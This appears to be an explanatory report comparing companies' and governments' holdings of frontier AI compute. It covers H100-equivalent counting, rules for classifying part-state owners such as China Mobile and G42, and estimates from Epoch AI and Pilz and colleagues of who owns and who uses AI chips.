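# How Much Frontier AI Capability Companies Hold Compared with Governments

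## What it means to hold frontier AI capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the resources used to build them. As of late 2026, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train most of these models. Governments buy these companies' products, regulate them, fund some research and run their own supercomputers.

Governments once held a larger share of frontier AI capability than they do now. In 2019 the fastest known AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and was more than 50 times as fast. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) attribute this shift to the commercial value of AI. As a result, they say, academic researchers can no longer afford the largest machines,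 and governments may lose track of what AI can do because companies tend to publish less about their work.

Comparisons of companies with governments usually concern who can build the most capable AI systems, who can inspect them, who can direct what they do, and who can stop them. An actor can easily have one of these powers without the others. A state with no frontier model may still have the legal power to shut one down, and a national laboratory with an enormous supercomputer may be unable to inspect a model that a company uses only internally. Outsiders know particularly little about such models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

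### From chips to a finished model

Building a frontier model takes compute, researchers, data and money. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them.

Developers build a frontier AI model in stages, each of which relies on a different input. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other material, which takes a lot of human labour. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This stage needs less compute but many more skilled workers. Finally, the developers integrate the model into software, release it and keep updating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*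 puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even that figure leaves out much of what a developer needs. The research group Epoch AI found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the named model takes only a minority of research compute; experiments at various scales come before it. Developers also need chips after training, because every answer takes compute to produce. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, take more. An organisation with a copy of a frontier model but few chips could serve only a few users.

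Analysts can count finished models and at least roughly measure compute, researchers and money. They mostly can't measure training data, because developers disclose little about it. The available counts give different shares without contradicting each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public tracker, lists rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, so a count of chips by owner gives it a share close to zero, while a count of leading models puts it near the top. Spending totals can also mislead. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure that year (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and not to generative AI. A count of researchers gives the same weight to someone with a few hundred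 chips as to someone with a hundred thousand.

Developers can also approach the frontier cheaply through distillation, which these counts measure poorly. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it requires a stronger model, distillation spreads capability without directly advancing the frontier, and an organisation that relies on it depends on whoever trained the teacher.

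### Ownership, use, access and control

"Holding" AI capability can mean several things, as one data centre shows. Epoch AI lists a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Suppose a hypothetical government agency signs a contract to use Claude, Anthropic's model, and its requests run on chips at New Carlisle.

| Question | What it means | Holder at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
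| Who owns it? | Holds title to the chips | Amazon |
| Who uses it? | Runs its own work on them | Anthropic |
| Who has access? | May use the capability under a contract | The agency |
| Who controls it? | Can decide what happens to it, over the others' objections | In the last resort the US government, through legislation and the courts |

The last row needs some justification. Day-to-day control is split. Amazon could switch the machines off, Anthropic decides what to train there and on what terms customers may use Claude, and the agency can do little more than cancel its contract. But a statute or a court order could bind both companies, and neither company has a comparable power over the government. This does not mean the government has a suitable law ready or would want to use it.

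A government can also have a veto over a foreign site that it neither owns nor uses. Epoch AI lists a campus in the United Arab Emirates as owned by G42, an Emirati company, and used by OpenAI. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could use its hold over AI chip production to cut off chips to foreign sovereign projects if they threatened American dominance.

Ownership seems the most clearly defined of the four, though it is still somewhat imprecise. Epoch AI assigns owners informally. A developer or outside investors may own part of a site through a joint venture, and some owners are part company and part state.

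Companies and governments can use AI compute they don't own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) described a deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from a rival developer for up to $15 billion a year. In principle a government could rent on the same scale, and public bodies can already use private machines through cloud services, so counting only the compute governments own understates what they can use. Price limits this access. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can pay.

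A company that uses chips does not always control them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI may be unable to switch those chips to research. Cloud companies have similar arrangements with Anthropic. Including or excluding these chips changes estimates of the two developers' chip use by around 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

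Access comes in stronger and weaker forms. An agency that uses a model over the internet depends on the company to keep providing it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the agency controls its own copy, which nobody can recall. But it gives up some capability. In October 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

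### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them misleads. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{8-bit speed of the chip}}{\text{8-bit speed of the H100}}$$

"8-bit" refers to how finely the chip represents each number. A chip gets through coarse 8-bit numbers faster than finer 16-bit ones, and the major AI labs now use 8-bit arithmetic widely. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so one million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 manages 1,299 trillion operations, or about 0.66 of an H100. New Carlisle had roughly 700,000 of those at the end of 2025, which comes to a little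 over 460,000 H100e. (Epoch AI's own estimate for the site is 470,000.)

Other studies measure computing power by 16-bit speed and get different numbers. Pilz and colleagues do so for most of their trends, and the choice can matter a lot in their dataset. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the 16-bit computing power in it and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Converted to H100e on the 8-bit basis, the totals are 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits counts for only half as many H100e in the second comparison. Presumably the Chinese machines contained more chips of that kind. The choice has less effect on the split between companies and governments. Companies owned about 80% of the total at 16 bits, and about 85% when each machine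 is counted at its best speed.

Epoch AI thinks the choice of number format makes little difference for most chips, because speed usually rises in proportion as the format shrinks. Pilz and colleagues are more cautious, calling the H100-equivalent (H100e) an unstandardised measure that gives only a general sense of scale. They also use the term in two different senses in the same paper. Anyone comparing two H100e totals should check which speed each is based on.

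The speeds are also theoretical peaks. A chip's actual speed depends on its memory and on how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. This matters most for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best common unit available, but it only roughly indicates how many agents an owner could run.

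### Stocks, flows and one very large job

A stock is the amount that exists at a moment, such as the chips installed on 31 December, while a flow is the amount that moves over a period, such as a year's spending on chips. Comparing companies by stock can give a very different result from comparing them by flow. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it had roughly 68% as much compute at the end of that year (about 1.2 million H100e to OpenAI's 1.7 million). Anthropic's spending may have come late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper. The figures for Anthropic are also less certain, since the main evidence for its capacity is an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor.

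The distinction matters more because the stock of AI compute is growing quickly. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it at year's end was less than a year old. A government that held 3% of the stock in January, kept all its chips and bought no more would have held about 1% by the end of December.

Cumulative chip sales overstate the stock of chips in use, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running; if it takes six, about 12 million. Flows need to be compared over the same length of time. OpenAI's Stargate project was announced at up to $500 billion over four years, or up to $125 billion a year, which is about one and a half times the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Comparing the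 two totals directly would make Stargate look more than six times as large. A government fund that will last a decade also needs to be converted to an annual figure.

Finally, having a share of the world's compute is different from being able to run one very large training job. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers disclose little about newer models, so the true record is probably higher. In March 2025, Colossus could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. If it achieved 40% of that in practice, as Pilz and colleagues assume, a run of Grok 4's size would take about ten weeks. A university cluster of 200 H100s would need nearly two centuries. A thousand such clusters would add as much to the world total as Colossus did then, but they could not simply be combined for one training run, because the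 chips in a run must exchange data constantly.

The size of the largest single site therefore matters as well as the total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The constraint may be loosening. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly each trained a model across several large sites, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common because the biggest runs will need more electricity than any single location can easily supply. If they are right, an organisation's combined compute will become a better measure of what it can train than its largest machine. That would help an owner of several large, well-connected campuses far more than a ministry with small clusters scattered among its universities.

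## Classifying owners that are part company and part state

Anyone comparing the compute held by companies and governments has to classify each owner, and some belong partly to both groups. China Mobile is a publicly traded company that sells phone contracts and cloud services, but the Chinese state holds about 70% of its shares. Amazon runs data centres that only US government agencies and their cleared contractors may use. The chairman of G42, the Emirati company whose campus OpenAI uses, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

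### The rules in use

Pilz and colleagues classify an AI supercomputer as private if a company owns it and public if a government body or a university does. It is mixed if it has both kinds of owner, or if a private project got more than 25% of its funding from a government. In March 2025, companies owned 80% of the computing power and about 15% was public, which leaves roughly 5% mixed.

The 25% threshold therefore hardly affects their result. Counting every mixed machine as public would raise the public share to only about 20%. The meaning of "company" could matter more. Read literally, the rule counts a machine owned by China Mobile as private, because China Mobile is a company. Most outsiders can't check how often this happened, because Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, conceals the names of Chinese systems to protect its sources. The public version gives a sector for 473 of 482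 machines but an owner for only 284.

Official definitions of a state-owned company start from voting rights instead of funding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) applies to any enterprise in which the state ultimately holds most of the voting rights or has "an equivalent degree of control". The power to appoint the chief executive or most of the board can be enough, as can a minority stake if a shareholder agreement gives the state effective control. China Mobile is clearly state-owned under this definition.

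The EU's rules for national accounts, set out in the European Commission's *The Government Accounts*, are similar but list more signs of control, including conditions on loans and dependence on a single government customer. The basic test is whether public bodies can determine the entity's general policy.

Both sets of rules cover golden shares, which are usually tiny stakes that carry special rights, such as a veto over a sale. The OECD counts a golden share as control only if its powers are extensive enough. The European accountants ask whether those powers influence what the company does now. Powers the government could use only in an emergency don't count, although using them would usually trigger an immediate reclassification.

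China's official statistics use a different test, the "actual controller", meaning whoever can in practice govern a company's behaviour. Huang and Véron (2022), in *The Private Sector Advances in China*, found that this can understate the state's influence, because some companies with large state shareholders disclose no actual controller. They instead class a company as state-owned if the state holds more than 50% of its equity, mixed if it holds between 10% and 50%, and private if it holds less than 10%. These bands measure the state's influence as a shareholder. Huang and Véron treat the Communist Party's political influence over private companies separately, so a company they class as private may still have to listen to the Party.

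### Five tests, and a case where each misleads

These rules use five kinds of evidence: equity and votes, funding, the appointment of managers, first use of the resource, and legal power to compel. Each can lead to the wrong classification when used alone.

Equity is usually the easiest to look up, but it can mislead. At the end of 2020, the central government's shareholding agency held 23.3% of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and a state chip fund known as the Big Fund held another 9.72%. Together they held 33%, yet SMIC disclosed no actual controller. Guidance from China's securities regulator suggests that a listed company may have none if, among other conditions, no shareholder has 30% of the votes, and neither state holder reached that level alone. The European rules avoid this problem by adding up the shares of all public bodies.

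Chains of companies make classification harder. In a worked example, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) considers a Chinese government stake of 25% in an Australian company that in turn owns 25% of an American one. Multiplying the two gives 6.25%, well below the department's 25% threshold, so it does not treat the American company as controlled by the Chinese government. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* points out that Indonesia's official definition counts a company as state-owned only if the state directly owns at least 51%. This excludes Maurel & Prom, a French oil company in which Indonesia's state oil company has a substantial stake. Differences like these led Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, in *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises*, to apply one definition worldwide.

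Votes can also mislead when shares are unequal or shareholders don't vote. According to draft guidance from the UN Statistics Division, a small, organised minority can control a company when many other shareholders are passive.

A company's funding sources can reveal some state involvement that its shareholdings don't, but they are harder to trace. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture capital funds in 2024. If a privately managed fund with that mix of money bought 30% of an AI start-up, the state would have indirectly paid for 24.6% of the company (0.82 × 0.30), just under a 25% threshold, but the start-up's share register would show only a private investor.

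A large share of state money doesn't necessarily mean that the central government gives the orders. Wang describes money passing from a national fund to regional funds and then to private managers, each adding conditions. Local officials, for instance, often want companies to reinvest in their area. The European accountants treat an entity funded almost entirely by public money as publicly controlled only if the conditions attached to the money effectively dictate its policy. Small sums can matter too. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a study of Chinese AI companies that had received both government and private venture capital. The government invested first in 71% of them, which may have served as a signal to private investors.

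The power to appoint managers is probably the best single sign of control, but it fails for one of the clearest cases of state ownership. The US Department of Energy owns the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the laboratory for the department and employs its director and staff. Someone who looked only at who hires the managers might therefore classify Oak Ridge as a private laboratory.

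First use means priority when several people want the same machine. The OECD accepts long-term preferential use of all or a substantial part of a company's assets as a possible form of control. Only the US government may use Amazon's classified cloud regions, so its claim to them is as strong as it could be. But Amazon still owns them, and the government relies on it for staff, software and replacement chips. The test also gives different answers for a company and for one of its assets. Under the European rules, selling everything to the government is a sign of government control, and having other customers is a sign against it. Amazon has millions of other customers, so the government doesn't control the company, even though it has exclusive use of one part of the business.

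Legal power to compel is the least useful of the five for telling owners apart, because every government can compel the companies on its territory to do some things. The OECD doesn't normally count genuine regulation as control. The European rules count regulation as control only when it is so tight that it effectively dictates a company's general policy. Under those rules, a government can set prices in an industry without controlling its companies.

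### Eight holders coded

The table applies the five tests to eight holders, using what was publicly known about their ownership at the end of 2025. "Yes" means that the government of the holder's home country has the lever, and "partly" means that it has a weaker form of it. The last column is based only on the first four tests. A state-owned company is one in which the government has a controlling stake. A state-backed holder is privately run but has substantial government money, shares or guaranteed demand.

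| Holder | Equity and votes | Over 25% of funding | Appoints managers | First use | Law can compel | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory cluster | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Public sector |
| Classified cloud region run by Amazon | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | State-backed |
| China Mobile | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | State-owned |
| Alibaba | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Private |
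| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | Yes | Private |
| G42 | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Yes | State-backed |
| Humain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | State-owned |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | Yes | Private |

Several of these codes are judgement calls. China Mobile gets a "no" for funding because it can pay for data centres out of its own revenue. Taken literally, the rule used by Pilz and colleagues would then class its machines as private and those of Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up and financed, as mixed. That seems wrong, since China Mobile has been state-owned from its creation. Alibaba gets a "partly" because a state-linked investor reportedly took a 1% stake, with a board seat, in one of its media subsidiaries. A French state bank's small stake in Mistral is below the 10% floor that Huang and Véron use.

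G42 is the hardest to classify. An Abu Dhabi sovereign fund has a stake, and the chairman is a brother of the UAE's president. Most definitions of state ownership weren't written to cover a ruling family's private holdings. However, the Department of Energy's guidance on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea counts shares held by senior officials as the government's, and the department also treats officials' families as extensions of government control. The same rule would probably make G42 state-owned if it were applied to Abu Dhabi.

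The state's share of the sample depends almost entirely on the rule:

| What counts as the state's | Holders | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Only what a government body holds title to | 1 | 12.5% |
| The above, plus state-owned companies | 3 | 37.5% |
| The above, plus any other full or partial lever except the law | 6 | 75% |
| The above, plus legal power to compel | 8 | 100% |

The eight holders were chosen because they are hard to classify, and each counts once regardless of size, so these percentages are not estimates for the world. In a worldwide total, the middle two rows would probably matter less. The hyperscalers, the few companies with very large cloud data centres, own most of the world's AI compute. Apart from some government-only capacity, the first four tests would count very little of it as the state's. Only the legal test would count most of their chips as the state's,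 so it would change the worldwide total more than all the other tests combined.

### Whether the power to compel counts as holding

Some people argue that all Chinese companies should count as state capability, because none of them could refuse an order from Beijing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Regulators have also shown that they can hurt the largest private companies. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and removed the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps from app stores, after which DiDi had to give up its New York listing.

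The U.S. Department of Energy already applies a rule of this kind when it decides which battery suppliers are "foreign entities of concern". It counts any company based or producing in China, whoever owns it. A company outside China counts if the Chinese government holds at least 25% of its votes, board seats or equity. The department chose 25% because other US regulations already used that figure as a sign of control. A private company based in China is therefore a foreign entity of concern, but its American subsidiary isn't automatically one if it produces in the United States. If the same rule applied to AI, DeepSeek would count as controlled by the Chinese state, while a data centre that Alibaba ran abroad through a local subsidiary might not.

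The usual reply is that if the power to direct a company is enough to count it as part of the state in China, it must be enough in the United States, because Washington has such powers too. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers, and surveillance law can force them to hand over communications in secret. US agencies have also taken shares and voting rights in private companies, mostly in sectors such as critical minerals and semiconductors. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require certain AI companies to transfer 50% of their equity to a public fund, along with votes and board seats. Exactly 50% would still leave them "mixed" in the bands that Huang and Véron use, which require more than half for a company to count as state-owned.

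In the dataset from Pilz and colleagues, counting China's 15% of the computing power as state-held would raise the public share from about 15% to at most 30%, since some of it may already be counted as public. Companies elsewhere would still hold about 65% or more. Treating the 75% located in the United States the same way would leave almost nothing in private hands. These figures are approximate because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

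Companies can resist their government more easily in the United States than in China. When President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952, the owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies covered by the sovereign wealth fund bill could also challenge it as unconstitutional. A Chinese company has no realistic chance of defeating the country's leadership in court. This is a good reason to think that Beijing's legal power counts for more than Washington's, though the difference is one of degree.

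Beijing's orders also don't always work. Wang cites a plan to send compute-heavy work to China's western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, but many were outside those provinces. A campaign by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, against ruinous price competition had produced no meaningful results when Wang wrote. The central government can punish a particular company severely and still struggle to steer an industry, partly because local officials have their own goals.

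What a government could obtain by compulsion also matters. A government could probably seize chips or a copy of a model's weights fairly quickly. Forcing the company's researchers to keep producing better models would be harder, since they could leave or work badly. A legal order therefore gives a government a better claim on existing capability than on future capability, and existing capability loses value fast in a field where most chips are less than a year old.

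It seems better to record legal power separately, as a form of last-resort control, than to count it as holding. It should then be recorded for every country. A total that includes it only for China mixes the comparison between states and companies with the comparison between China and everyone else. Epoch AI's tracker of chip owners keeps these comparisons separate. Its "China" category covers companies based in the country and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.

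## Who owns and who uses AI computing power

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% by March 2025. Over the same period, the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. These figures, from Pilz and colleagues, are the best evidence on how ownership changed over several years. Epoch AI has better estimates for the end of 2025, which cover chips instead of whole machines and treat owners and users separately.

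### Five hundred AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset because the standard list of fast computers, the Top500, is a poor guide to AI computing power. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and cloud companies have little reason to, since the test occupies a machine that could be earning money. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16-bit or less precise ones. Microsoft's Eagle gets a similar Top500 result to Fugaku, which belongs to a Japanese public research institute, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits.

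A machine qualified for the new dataset if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest AI supercomputer when it began operating. The minimum rose from the equivalent of about 35 H100s in 2019 to 2,000 in March 2025, so a university that installed 500 H100s in 2025 would not appear. If universities own an unusually large number of these smaller clusters, the public share in the dataset is somewhat too low.

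To find machines, the researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day periods, and then country by country. A language model picked out names and chip counts, and the researchers checked each candidate by hand. They also took entries from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's database of notable models. This gave them 501 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. To calculate the sector shares, they took the 470 machines they were confident had operated and classed each one's ownership as private, public or mixed.

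The table lists the fastest AI supercomputer at several dates. Costs cover hardware only, in 2025 dollars.

| Date | Fastest machine | Owner | H100e (16-bit) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Department of Energy | 3,492 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state supercomputing centre | 6,008 | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US Department of Energy | 14,566 | $600 million |
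| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,576 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

These H100e figures use 16-bit speeds, unlike Epoch AI's, which use 8-bit. Summit's speed in one of the paper's footnotes is ten times the one used for this table. That must be a misprint, because it would make Colossus only about six times as fast as Summit, and the ratio given in the same passage is more than 50. OceanLight's place is debatable because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary computer chips, and Pilz and colleagues hesitated over whether to count them as AI chips.

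Governments owned the fastest machine until at least June 2023, and companies have owned it since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle campus became the largest in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100e, and sites owned by Microsoft and Meta have also been the largest.

The most expensive government machines in the dataset were Frontier and El Capitan, which cost about $600 million each. Colossus cost nearly 12 times as much. El Capitan, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's speed for about 9% of the cost. Public buyers often get bigger discounts on hardware, so dollar comparisons between sectors probably exaggerate how far the public machines are behind. Many of the company figures are also estimates that could be wrong by a factor of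 up to three.

### What the growth rates imply

The public sector's computing power did not shrink. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, public clusters' total computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, while private clusters' grew 2.7-fold. (The gap between the fastest machines was much the same: the leading private ones grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.)

Suppose companies start in 2019 with 40 units of compute and the public sector with 60, and both grow at these rates for six years:

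$$40 \times 2.7^6 \approx 15{,}500 \qquad 60 \times 1.8^6 \approx 2{,}040$$

$$\text{private share} = \frac{15{,}500}{15{,}500 + 2{,}040} \approx 88\%$$

In this calculation, the public share of compute falls from 60% to 12% because public compute grows 34-fold while private compute grows 387-fold.

The observed private share was about 80%, eight points below the calculated 88%. Part of the difference arises because the calculation leaves out mixed machines, which made up roughly 5% of the total in 2025. Including them lowers the calculated share to 84%. Companies also started slightly below 40%. If they had started at 35%, the calculation would give 86% before any adjustment for mixed machines.

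The rest of the difference probably comes from the growth rates, which are rounded and smooth over six uneven years, so small errors compound. If public compute had grown 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold, the same calculation would give almost exactly 80%. The companies' share also rises to about 85% if each machine is counted at its best speed instead of at 16 bits. So the calculation and the data agree about as well as could be expected.

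A larger problem is that the true public share in 2025 was probably well under 15%. Governments publicise their machines much more than companies do, so the searches probably found a larger fraction of them. Pilz and colleagues think their data may understate the shift for this reason. If they had found every public machine but only 10–20% of the world's total capacity, the public share would be between 1.5% and 3%. They surely didn't find every public machine, so the true share was probably higher than that.

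Governments' 60% share in 2019 also needs some caution, because it counts all hardware that could do AI work. Summit and other supercomputers of its time contained AI chips, but laboratories built them to serve many branches of science, and companies ran the vast majority of the big AI training runs even then. Governments' share of the hardware in use for AI must have been a good deal smaller.

### Following the chips to their owners

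Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead uses chip sales to work out who owns AI compute. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. This avoids the main weakness of searching for machines, because a company can hide a data centre more easily than Nvidia can hide its revenue.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from the designer's revenue and typical chip prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has so many customers and often sells through server manufacturers.

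Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI starts from their figures. In 2024 Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Oracle provided perhaps 5%, though only one research firm had published an estimate for it.

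Most of these analyst figures date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted them for the rest of 2025. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure, which seemed unlikely in a year when that expenditure was growing fast, presumably because of AI. The reasoning is sensible, but it makes the 2025 split between individual companies partly a matter of judgement. The combined total is more certain because Nvidia's own statements constrain it.

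Five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They bought only a little over half of Nvidia's AI chips, and most of the gap between that share and their share of all AI compute comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs.

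An older version of these figures shows the five companies' share rising from about 60% to two-thirds. Most of the difference between two-thirds and the current 71% comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) found in April 2026. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for miscellaneous owners, which inflated that category and the world total by around 1 million H100e. The correction lowered the world total from 21 million to 20 million, so the five companies' 14 million went from two-thirds of the total to 70%.

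The tracker has no category for governments. Chinese customers of all kinds owned just over 5% of the compute, not counting smuggled chips, which leaves about 24% for everyone else. Governments and universities outside China shared that remainder with smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, thousands of other businesses, and xAI, whose data centres had nearly 3% of the world total. The public share outside China therefore can't have been much more than a fifth, and was probably far lower.

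El Capitan runs at 22% of Colossus's speed, which makes it equal to about 44,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 45 times El Capitan's computing power.

### From owners to users

The hyperscalers rent out much of what they own, so the companies that train the best-known models barely appear among the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and inference (running finished models for users) at the end of 2025. The last column of the table gives each estimate as a share of 16 million H100e, roughly the amount running worldwide at that time if new chips take three months to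 install.

| Developer | H100e, median estimate | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta | 6% |
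| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. In May 2026 Epoch AI had already concluded that their combined share was probably under half. If installation takes six months, only 12 million H100e are running, and the share rises to 51%.

The estimate for OpenAI is the easiest to follow because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips do much more computation per watt, and a fleet of only those chips would equal about 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of chips, and Epoch AI assumes that it added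 new ones in the proportions in which Nvidia was selling them, which gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

Google DeepMind's interval is much wider. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Gemini, Google's own model. The other half goes to DeepMind and to older products such as ad-ranking systems. Google doesn't publish how it divides that half, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

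Google and Meta are the only companies that are both big owners and big users of AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own huge numbers of chips, but much of their importance at the frontier comes from the companies that rent those chips. Some of the chips that the five developers don't use run recommendation systems or models for images, biology and robotics. Others serve smaller language-model developers and customers who run open-weight models. Well over half of all AI chips may be used for such other work, so a total count is a limited guide to frontier AI.

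OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and about half for inference. In 2024, a larger share went to research and training.

Government use is hard to find in these figures. When a US agency uses Claude, the chips that process its questions count towards Anthropic's total, or sometimes a cloud company's. If the agency runs its own software on Amazon's cloud, the chips are counted only among those Amazon owns. Epoch AI's user estimates cover five American developers and no public bodies, so they don't measure how much compute governments use through contracts.

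The developers' share has probably risen since 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud bill for all of 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew more slowly, by about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

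These growth rates can't last long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. It reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

Developers are also beginning to own compute. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the AI labs as turning into hyperscalers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and it also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. SpaceXAI owns most of the compute it uses and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

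### Why companies pulled ahead

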